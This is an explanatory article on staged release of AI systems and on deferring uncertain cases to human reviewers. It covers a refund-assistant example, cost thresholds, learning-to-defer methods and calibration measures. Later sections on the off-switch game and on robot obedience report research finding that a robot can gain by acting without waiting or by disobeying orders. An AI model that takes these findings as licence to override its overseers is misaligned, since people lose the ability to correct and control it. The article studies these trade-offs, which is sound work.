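# Staged deployment of AI systems and deferral to humans when confidence is uncertain

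## Release decisions and case-by-case deferral

In staged deployment, an organisation first uses an AI system on a small share of its cases or users, then extends it to more if the results hold up. In deferral, the system hands some cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. A release decision determines whether the whole system may go into use and for how many people, while a deferral decision determines whether the system should act on a particular output or a person should look at it first. Both depend on how often the system is wrong, which the organisation can only estimate because it checks a limited number of cases and later cases may differ.

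An organisation needs to decide on release and deferral together. A system that makes many mistakes may still be fit for release if it defers most of the cases it would get wrong, while a more accurate system may be unfit if it acts alone on the cases it gets wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Whether an agent that is right on 80% of cases is ready for release depends on whether the organisation can identify the other 20% and send them to a person, and on how much that review costs.

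### The terms, and an example

This section and later ones use an invented example in which a retailer's assistant decides 10,000 refund requests a week. Wrongly approving or wrongly refusing a refund costs 100. A human review costs 6, and reviewers are wrong in 2% of cases.

The assistant gives each decision a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely the decision is to be correct. It might give 0.97 to a claim for a damaged parcel with a clear photograph, and 0.70 to a claim with contradictory dates. *Calibration* is how closely these scores match the actual success rate. If reviewers check 1,000 decisions that scored 0.9 and find about 900 correct, the assistant is well calibrated in that range. If they find 750 correct, it is overconfident there. Finding 18 correct out of only 20 would give the same 90% success rate but much weaker evidence of good calibration. *Calibration uncertainty*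 is doubt about how well the scores match actual success. It arises when the sample is small, and again whenever the requests change after the check.

The *threshold* is the confidence score above which the assistant acts alone. With a threshold of 0.92, which the next section derives from the costs above, the assistant decides a request scored 0.95 and leaves one scored 0.90. It has *abstained* if nobody then takes up the second request, and *deferred* if a reviewer decides it. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. In general, deferring costs the fee for consulting the expert plus the loss from the expert's own mistakes (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*). For a refund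 request, that comes to 6 plus 2% of 100, or 8 on average.

*Coverage* is the share of cases the system handles alone. At the chosen threshold, the assistant handles 7,000 of the 10,000 requests, so its coverage is 70%. Its *selective error rate* is the share of those 7,000 requests, not of all 10,000, that it gets wrong. Here it makes 210 wrong decisions, a rate of 3%. Reviewers make another 60 mistakes on the 3,000 deferred requests, so customers receive 270 wrong decisions out of 10,000, a combined error rate of 2.7% for the assistant and reviewers.

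A *stage* is the amount of work the system is currently allowed to take on. In the first stage, *shadow mode*, it runs on real requests but its outputs have no effect. Later stages might allow it to handle 500 requests a week, then 2,000, then all 10,000. A *release gate* is a rule, set in advance, for what evidence is required to move to the next stage. The retailer might decide that the assistant moves from 500 requests to 2,000 once reviewers have checked 400 of its unaided decisions and found no more than 12 wrong.

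### Where the two ideas come from

The option to reject a case comes from work on machines that read characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings, and asked which system would do best under those weights. In 1970 he gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. A machine that rejects more doubtful characters misreads fewer, and for the best possible system the error rate follows directly from the reject function. Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates, is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold.

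The idea was practical from the start. In later tests of character readers by NIST, the US standards institute, systems could supply a confidence between 0 and 1 for each image. The testers used these confidences to set the order in which to reject images, then plotted error rate against rejection rate. Mao traces the work from there to "selective classification", in which researchers from 2010 studied the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and on to systems that learn when to defer.

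A classifier may reject an input for two reasons, which *Classification with Reject Option* calls ambiguity and novelty. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous. A letter from an alphabet absent from the training data is novel, and the classifier's probabilities for the known characters may not reveal this.

Staged release became a subject of debate in AI when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and at first released only a much smaller version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned from the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called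 the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It staggered the releases so that it could study each model before releasing a larger one, and to give other people time to adapt. For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish something similar, what use and misuse had come to light, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

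By November OpenAI had some findings to go on:

- In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last step seemed to add little risk of that kind.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low for the detector to work on its own.
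- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

These findings informed OpenAI's judgement but were not a release gate in the sense used here, because OpenAI had named factors without setting numerical thresholds for proceeding to the next stage. The closest it came was in August, when it wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan for the largest model. The evidence on misuse was also thin. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums and acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups were much harder to observe.

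OpenAI did not control the pace alone, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student who had rebuilt the model decided not to publish it after talking to researchers, while another group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Some laboratories did adopt staged release, including the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington with GROVER, a similar model.

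The decision was controversial. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended it, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people will misuse what they release. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the staged release as an attempt to buy time and proposed independent audits during it. A neutral board would choose who gets early access, because auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing that access if they report unflattering results.

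Staging also requires the developer to keep control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release its weights (the parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model) later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. After a leak like this, the developer can't do a *rollback*, which would return everyone to an earlier version or a narrower stage. The retailer runs its assistant on systems it controls, so it can cut the assistant back from 2,000 requests to 500 the same afternoon.

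### Why one accuracy figure settles neither decision

Some gates depend on a single number. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of simulated tests, requires a senior operator's approval between 80% and 95%, and blocks it below 80%. This kind of gate is simple to run, but the refund example shows how much it can miss.

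If the assistant also decided the 3,000 deferred requests and got 20% of them wrong, it would make 600 more errors, for a total of 810 and an overall accuracy of 91.9%. A second assistant has the same overall accuracy, but its confidence scores are unrelated to its mistakes. It also defers the 3,000 requests with the lowest scores, but these are no harder for it than the rest, so it gets 8.1% of the remaining 7,000 wrong. A third assistant is less accurate, at 85%, but its scores are informative. With a higher threshold, it handles only 4,000 requests alone and gets 3% of them wrong. The table is based on a 2% reviewer error rate for all three assistants, which is generous because deferred requests tend to be harder.

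| Arrangement | Wrong decisions a week | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide all 10,000 requests | 200 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| First assistant decides all 10,000 | 810 | 81,000 | 0 | 81,000 |
| First assistant decides 7,000, people 3,000 | 270 | 27,000 | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| Second assistant (uninformative scores) decides 7,000, people 3,000 | 627 | 62,700 | 18,000 | 80,700 |
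| Third assistant (weaker) decides 4,000, people 6,000 | 240 | 24,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 |

The first two assistants have the same accuracy and coverage, but the first saves the retailer 35,000 a week compared with people alone, while the second costs slightly more than having no assistant. The third assistant is less accurate but lets through the fewest errors, though it requires more human review. A release gate set at 90% accuracy would pass the second assistant and fail the third.

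Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For agent and clinician together to reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. A ranking by accuracy would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, even though it needed more human review.

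A highly accurate model can still produce confidence scores that don't help decide which cases to defer. *System Switch* (2026) reports a test on 600 questions in which a fast model passed its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. Choosing cases by confidence beat choosing them at random only for models whose confidence was informative. For the two models most accurate without task-specific training, it made no difference.

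Accuracy also counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while the newer model abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. Even so, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, so these results don't show that it was safe to leave unsupervised on such questions.

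The severity of a failure also matters. The refund example sets every error at 100 to keep the sums simple, but real errors vary far more. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate gives a badly formatted reply the same weight as a deleted file. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

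Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer looks at the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful with that kind of review but unacceptable where its output is the final action.

### Judging the system together with its deferral rule

A release gate therefore has to test the system together with its deferral rule. Chatrath and colleagues do this in two steps. They first look for the cheapest review policy that reaches the required reliability on one set of cases. They then freeze that policy and test it on cases not used to choose it. The system and policy qualify only if results on the second set statistically support the claim that they meet the reliability target.

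How many answers a system can release without human review depends on how much evidence experts have gathered about its errors, as well as on the system itself. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answers questions about financial reports, a second model scores each answer, and low-scoring answers go back for revision or, eventually, to an expert. Human experts checked a sample of the answers that candidate release rules would have let through. With a tolerance of 5% errors, the share of questions the system could handle alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert checks accumulated, although neither model changed. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%. Cho and Sun also prove that lowering the score threshold never reduces the share of answers released, but does not necessarily move the error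 rate among them consistently up or down. An organisation therefore has to check the answers a stricter threshold would release rather than assume that it is safer.

*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a release gate with three outcomes: deploy, block, or refer to a person. The third applies when the tests are inconclusive or have covered too little of the agent's behaviour. An uncertain release decision then goes to a human, as an uncertain refund request does.

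Passing a gate approves only the combination of assistant, threshold and reviewer workload that the organisation tested. If the retailer lowers the threshold to clear a backlog, or installs a new version of the assistant, the old results no longer apply to the system in use. Reviewer workload also changes as the deployment grows. If 30% of requests are deferred, reviewers get 150 cases a week at the 500-request stage and 3,000 at full scale, so an error rate of 2% at the first stage is weak evidence of the rate at the last.

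## When a case should go to a person

The assistant in the refund example acts alone when its confidence score is above 0.92. The retailer sets that threshold by comparing the expected cost of a decision by the assistant with the expected cost of a decision by a reviewer.

### The cost rule

Take a request that the assistant will decide correctly with probability p. If the assistant decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 100, because a wrong decision costs 100. If a reviewer decides, the expected cost is the 8 worked out earlier: 6 for the review and 2 for the reviewer's mistakes. The assistant should act alone when

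(1 − p) × 100 < 8, which means p > 0.92.

A request scored 0.95 has an expected loss of 5 if the assistant handles it and 8 if a reviewer does, so it stays with the assistant. At a score of 0.90, the assistant's expected loss is 10, so the request goes to a reviewer.

This is Chow's rule written in terms of costs. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state the rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*: if deferring has a constant cost c and an error costs 1, the system should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. Dividing the retailer's costs by 100 gives c = 0.08 and the same threshold. The table shows how changing one input affects the threshold.

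| Situation | Cost of deferring | Assistant acts alone above |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 6 + 2 = 8 | 92% |
| Reviewers are never wrong | 6 | 94% |
| A queue doubles the cost of a review | 12 + 2 = 14 | 86% |
| Reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases | 6 + 10 = 16 | 84% |
| An error costs 1,000 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 97.4% |

Making errors ten times as costly raises the threshold only to 97.4%. If reviewers are wrong in 2% of cases, the threshold stays below 98% however much an error costs, because above 98% the assistant is more reliable than they are. These figures also assume that the scores are well calibrated. If requests scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, each one the assistant keeps costs 15 on average instead of 5.

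Some developers set the threshold from targets because they cannot easily quantify the harm an error would do. *DEGRE*, a 2026 method for medical images by Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, targets 99% accuracy on the cases the system keeps and a rejection rate of 5%. Its formula adds up weighted penalties for missing each target and for poor calibration, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. On one set of head scans, the system rejected 6.67% of cases and was right on 92.86% of the rest, well below the accuracy target. When a system can't meet both targets, the weights determine how much accuracy is given up for fewer rejections, so whoever chooses them is still judging how much errors matter relative to reviews. The formula also penalises a rejection rate below 5%, even if the system doesn't need to reject that many cases.

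### Comparing the assistant and the reviewer on the same case

A reviewer error rate of 2% is an average, so reviewers may get nearly every simple claim right and do little better than guessing on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model's uncertain answer is the better one to use. The paper's alternative is *learning to defer*, in which developers train a system to take account of how well the person will do on the cases it hands over.

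Suppose the reviewer will decide a particular request correctly with probability q. Deferring costs 6 + (1 − q) × 100 and acting alone costs (1 − p) × 100, so deferring is cheaper only when the reviewer is over 6 percentage points more likely than the system to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that when reviews are free, the best possible system defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on that case.

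| Request | Assistant right | Reviewer right | Cost if assistant decides | Cost if reviewer decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged parcel with a clear photograph | 97% | 99% | 3 | 7 | Assistant |
| Contradictory dates that a reviewer can check with the courier | 70% | 97% | 30 | 9 | Reviewer |
| Missing parcel with no tracking record | 70% | 72% | 30 | 34 | Assistant |
| Possible repeat claim, hidden among hundreds of past orders | 90% | 80% | 10 | 26 | Assistant |

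With a fixed threshold of 0.92, the assistant defers the last three requests, and the four together cost 72 on average. Comparing the assistant with the reviewer on each request lowers this to 52. The missing parcel is hard for both, so a review adds a fee but removes almost none of the risk. The decision still has a 30% chance of being wrong. A retailer that finds this unacceptable needs more information about the parcel, which a second opinion on the same facts won't provide.

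To apply this rule, the retailer has to estimate q for each kind of request from records of reviewers' decisions on requests whose correct outcome is known. The records need not come from the reviewer who will take the case. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, because research has found common patterns in how people decide.

### What the training methods optimise

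Developers usually train a classifier to be right on as many cases as possible. In learning to defer, they train it to minimise the combined errors of the system and the person. For each training example, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is the system's loss if it decides the case and the person's if it defers.

Error counts are hard to minimise directly because they change in jumps as the model changes. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute. They give a classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers, and train it on the loss

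−log P(correct answer) − log P(defer),

including the second term only for examples that the person got right. Training thus pushes up the probability of the correct answer on every example, and the probability of deferring on those the person can handle. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a system which minimises this loss over all possible functions follows the best deferral rule.

Real models are more limited, which is one reason to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. A small model can then concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on artificial data with two groups of cases and a simulated expert who was good at one of them. When they trained the model to ignore examples the expert got right, the combined system was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than one that compared separately trained confidence estimates. Mao also describes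 two-stage methods, which leave an existing predictor unchanged and train only the deferral rule. These suit an organisation that bought its model from someone else.

The choice between methods depends on what a review costs. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs in ten categories and simulated a person from the labels that crowdworkers had given each image. The simulated person was right 95.22% of the time. The system trained with their loss decided 51.67% of the images alone, and the combined accuracy was 96.29%. A system that compared separate confidence estimates decided 79.48% alone, with a combined accuracy of 95.09%. Reviews were free in this test. At the retailer's prices, the more accurate system would cost 6.61 per case and the other 6.14, because the first sends more than twice as many cases to a person. An organisation should therefore include its own review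 fee in the loss, which Mozannar and Sontag's method allows.

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with simulated decision-makers. In one experiment, the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model because the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions in one subgroup. The best deferring systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker working alone, and deferred more often in the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. However, on the criminal records, where the task was to predict reoffending, the simulated decision-maker received information about whether the defendant had violently reoffended, which no judge would have. The experiment shows that a system can learn a decision-maker's strengths, but gives little idea of how much a court would gain from using one.

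Deferral can also make outcomes less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for hate speech and offensive language on tweets. They measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.449 for a system that chose between them by comparing confidence. An organisation that tests the model and the reviewers only separately would miss this increase.

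### When reviewers are busy

When cases are waiting for review, each additional case takes up the reviewer's time and delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its deferral rule. It defines the marginal cost of deferral as the fee for the review plus the expected rise in future costs from adding one case to the queue. The system should defer when the expected cost of its own error is higher than this marginal cost. As the queue grows, the marginal cost rises, so the system should defer fewer cases.

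When a backlog lowers the retailer's threshold to 86%, the assistant itself decides requests with a score of 88%, which would go to a reviewer on a quiet morning. Its selective error rate is therefore higher in busy periods, and a release test that covers only quiet weeks will underestimate it. If reviewers can take only 2,000 requests a week, the retailer should send them the 2,000 where review would save the most.

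Saketos and colleagues tested their rule on simulated queues, using answers from small language models to mathematics and medical questions. They set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, plus 0.03 per round for each case in the queue. The reviewers could finish a case in 35% of rounds. With these numbers, their formula never puts the threshold above about 69%, even when the queue is empty. A model that is right 75% of the time would always act alone, because there are too few reviewers to justify spending their time on its cases.

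The system also has to learn how reliable its confidence scores are while it is in use, but it gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If a few early successes make a score look reliable, the system stops deferring cases with that score and gets no further evidence about them. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. The system therefore defers more at first, though it still accounts for the queue.

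This mattered most on the medical questions. The confidence score was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed, and it was only weakly related to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the score as the true probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning policy. The study assumes experts are always right, so it doesn't cover cases that are hard for them too.

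### When more review makes results worse

Even if reviews were free and immediate, deferring too many cases could increase the number of errors. At a score of 0.99, the assistant makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 requests, while reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time would make 20 on the same requests. Sending those requests to reviewers would cost 6,000 in fees and lead to 10 more mistakes.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues found this pattern in ultrasound diagnosis in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024. They used 17,119 images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. About 14 of 66 doctors had assessed each examination, and tissue analysis supplied the correct diagnosis, so the researchers could calculate the combined error rate at every level of coverage, using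 the model's answer where it was confident and a doctor's answer elsewhere.

Referring the model's least certain cases to doctors improved results at first, because doctors were better than the model on those cases. Past a certain point, further referrals made results worse, because doctors began to receive cases that the model read more accurately. The best share of cases for the model to keep was 60% for one type of model and 95% for another. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the best combined systems scored about 4% higher than doctors or models alone on F1, which reflects both missed cancers and false alarms. They also needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

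A common way of evaluating such models would have hidden this result. It plots the model's error rate on the cases it keeps against its coverage. Because this leaves out the doctors' errors on the other cases, the model looks best when it answers nothing.

Konuk and colleagues used readings that doctors had already made, so they did not observe how doctors would behave with the system in a clinic. They also reported each model's results with its best-performing certainty measure, which probably makes the combined systems look somewhat better than they are. At unfamiliar hospitals and with unfamiliar machines, the best results required more referrals, and they warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work as well there.

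### Asking, abstaining and using more than one threshold

A system may have options besides acting and deferring. It can ask for information and keep the case, or abstain and leave the case undecided. Each option has its own drawbacks, so a single threshold may no longer be enough.

The simplest reason for a second threshold is that the two kinds of wrong decision may cost different amounts. Suppose wrongly approving a refund still costs the retailer 100, but wrongly refusing one costs 300 because the customer leaves. Reviewers are wrong 2% of the time in either direction. The assistant should then approve a claim when its probability of being valid is above about 88.5%, refuse it when that probability is below about 2.7%, and send it to a reviewer otherwise. Madras and colleagues also set two thresholds on one score, and their system passes when the score falls between them. Errors in the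 scores are another reason. Mao recounts that Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed a rule with several thresholds in 2000 for systems whose probability estimates were inaccurate.

A question is worth asking when the answer is likely to improve the decision. According to Montreuil and colleagues, extra information is worth obtaining exactly when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. The system must judge this before it sees the information.

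Suppose the retailer's assistant can ask a customer for a photograph, at a cost of 2 for the message and the delay. For some claims, a photograph leaves the assistant 99% sure 80% of the time, and the other 20% go to a reviewer. The expected cost of asking is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 8 for deferring straight away. Asking also has a lower expected cost than acting alone whenever the assistant's confidence is below 95.6%. A claim scored 0.94 would have gone through under the original rule, but now the assistant should ask for a photograph first.

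The assistant needs an estimate of how useful the answer to a question would be, as well as a confidence score, because two claims with the same score can need different treatment. If a claim has contradictory dates and a photograph would settle them only 10% of the time, asking for one costs 9.3 on average and the assistant should defer at once.

Extra information may be more useful to one decision-maker than to another. A photograph might help a reviewer who knows the product but do little for the assistant. Montreuil and colleagues therefore find the option with the lowest loss for each possible decision-maker, including the option of getting no extra information, and only then compare the decision-makers. They show that a natural-seeming training method gets this wrong. In their example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of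 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice, but the method selects the second expert because it counts the 0.90 against the first, even though nobody would choose to give that expert the advice.

Abstaining makes sense when leaving a case undecided does little harm. Suppose customers also ask the assistant about products. A wrong answer costs 10, saying it doesn't know costs 1, and a human answer costs at least 6. The assistant should answer when it is more than 90% confident and otherwise abstain, never deferring to a person. With refunds, somebody eventually has to decide, so abstaining mostly postpones the review.

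### The off-switch game

The retailer can say what counts as a wrong refund decision, but in other tasks the system may be unsure what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem using a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly how much the human values its planned action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 in either case.

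Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is harmful and worth −50. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is harmful. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot gains 5 by leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

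The gain from waiting comes from the information in the human's choice. If the switch went off at random, say from a lightning strike, the robot would learn nothing about the action and waiting would have no advantage. The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 1%, waiting raises the expected payoff by only 0.5. The game ignores the human's time, and subtracting even 1 from the payoff for it would then make acting the better choice. The same trade-off appears in the refund example, where the assistant keeps requests that it is very likely to get right.

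Human mistakes further weaken the case for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. In the numerical example above, if the human makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.4 and acting is worth 4. The robot should wait only if the human's error rate is below about 36%. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, waiting can be worthwhile at higher error rates, because the model assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the specific assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes, and shows that five statistics are always enough to determine the robot's choice.

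### Where the argument for deferring breaks down

A robot that keeps learning about a person's preferences will have less and less reason to defer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses a series of orders to work out what a person wants. They prove that unless the person is perfectly rational, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gained from disobeying, although it took longer to learn from their inconsistent orders.

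These results depend on the robot having an accurate model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be. If no preferences in its model would explain a sensible order, the robot may treat the order as a mistake. The refund assistant could have the same problem. If reviewers approve some late claims to keep loyal customers, but the assistant's data doesn't include loyalty, those approvals look like errors. The assistant would then underestimate the reviewers' judgment and defer too little.

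Giving the robot a model with extra, irrelevant features, by contrast, makes it more obedient, which Milli and colleagues consider the safer error. They also propose a warning sign for robots that estimate preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard method. Such a robot should follow a person's first order in nearly every case. If its estimates often favor disobeying first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient until the model is fixed.

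Another problem arises when the human and the robot know different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot without a key fact may choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous, which is a good reason to wait for her. But the human may be the one without the key fact. Suppose a robot wants to delete a folder and has confirmed that a backup exists, so the deletion is worth 10. The human can't see the backup and thinks there is an even chance that none exists, in which case the deletion would be worth −50. For her the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, so she refuses. Waiting is therefore worth 0 and acting is worth 10, even though she has reasoned correctly from what she knows. The robot can solve this problem by showing her the backup before it asks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to situations that the players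 can only partly observe.

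## Checking whether confidence scores can be trusted

The threshold of 0.92 works only if the assistant's scores match its actual success rate. If the assistant is right on only 88% of the requests it scores at 0.95, each one it decides costs 12 on average, compared with 8 for a reviewer. The retailer can't detect this from the scores alone, so it has to compare them with how often the assistant is right on requests whose correct decision is known.

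### Measuring calibration

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the assistant's decisions, including those it would have made on requests it defers to humans. Suppose also that the assistant uses only four confidence scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Decisions checked | Right | Success rate | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 591 | 98.5% | 0.005 | 0.0148 |
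| 0.95 | 100 | 88 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.1105 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.2200 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between score and success rate, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |success rate − average score|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of decisions in a group, and N is the total. For the table, ECE is 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.020.

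The *Brier score* compares the score of each single decision with its outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

A correct decision with a score of 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and an incorrect one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The average is 0.1105 for the 100 decisions with that score and 0.067 for all 1,000. Lower is better on both measures, and 0 is perfect.

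The retailer is losing money on the requests scored 0.95 despite a low ECE of 0.020. Those requests add only 0.007 to the ECE because there are few of them. The requests scored 0.60 add more, but the gap between their score and their true success rate costs nothing, since a reviewer should decide them whether that rate is 60% or 70%. The gap just above the threshold matters most. Sending the requests scored 0.95 to reviewers would save 4 on each, or 4,000 a week.

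A *reliability diagram* plots each group's score on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis, so the points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.95 lies 7 percentage points below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the point for 0.60 lies 10 above it. Wide groups can hide gaps like these. If the retailer puts all scores above 0.9 into one group, the 7-point gap shrinks to 1.4. Narrow groups hold few cases, so their measured success rates are less precise. With only 100 checked decisions, the true success rate at 0.95 could easily be several points away from 88%. The next section covers the statistical bounds that allow for this.

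### Why good calibration is not enough

Another assistant that made the same decisions as the one in the table, but gave every request a score of 0.919, its overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But the retailer couldn't use its scores to choose which requests to defer, because they would all be the same. With a threshold of 0.92, the assistant would defer every request, at a cost of 80,000 a week, and with a slightly lower threshold it would decide every request, at a cost of 81,000. The assistant in the table has a worse ECE but costs 45,000.

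The assistant in the table does have a better (lower) Brier score, 0.067 against 0.074, because the Brier score depends on how well confidence scores separate right decisions from wrong ones as well as on how well calibrated they are. But the difference is small, given that one assistant saves the retailer 35,000 a week and the other saves nothing.

Deferral requires scores that are mostly higher for right decisions than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant score and 0.80 for the scores in the table.

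The *risk-coverage curve* shows how useful this ranking is at each possible threshold by plotting the selective error rate, or "risk", against coverage. If the assistant in the table decides only the requests scored 0.99, its coverage is 60% and its selective error rate is 1.5%. Adding lower scores raises the error rate to 3% at 70% coverage, 5.7% at 90% and 8.1% at 100%. For the constant score, the line is flat at 8.1%, because deferring requests at random doesn't lower the error rate on the rest. Researchers often report the area under the curve, where lower is better. This measure also suits models that abstain without giving a number, for which ECE makes no sense, as *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) points out.

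A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) compared six small models as gates that decide, at each pause in a conversation, whether an earpiece assistant should offer the wearer a short hint. Over 28,058 pauses, RoBERTa-large ranked the pauses best but had the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.304. Gemma-3-1B came fifth in ranking but had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.043. Only 12% of the pauses called for a hint, so a useless gate that reported 12% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.105, better than RoBERTa-large's 0.138.

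Poor ranking is harder to repair than poor calibration. If the scores rank requests well, the retailer can use checked cases to find the score at which the assistant is right 92% of the time, even if that score isn't 92%. But if the scores rank requests badly, no threshold will help much.

### How a language model produces a score

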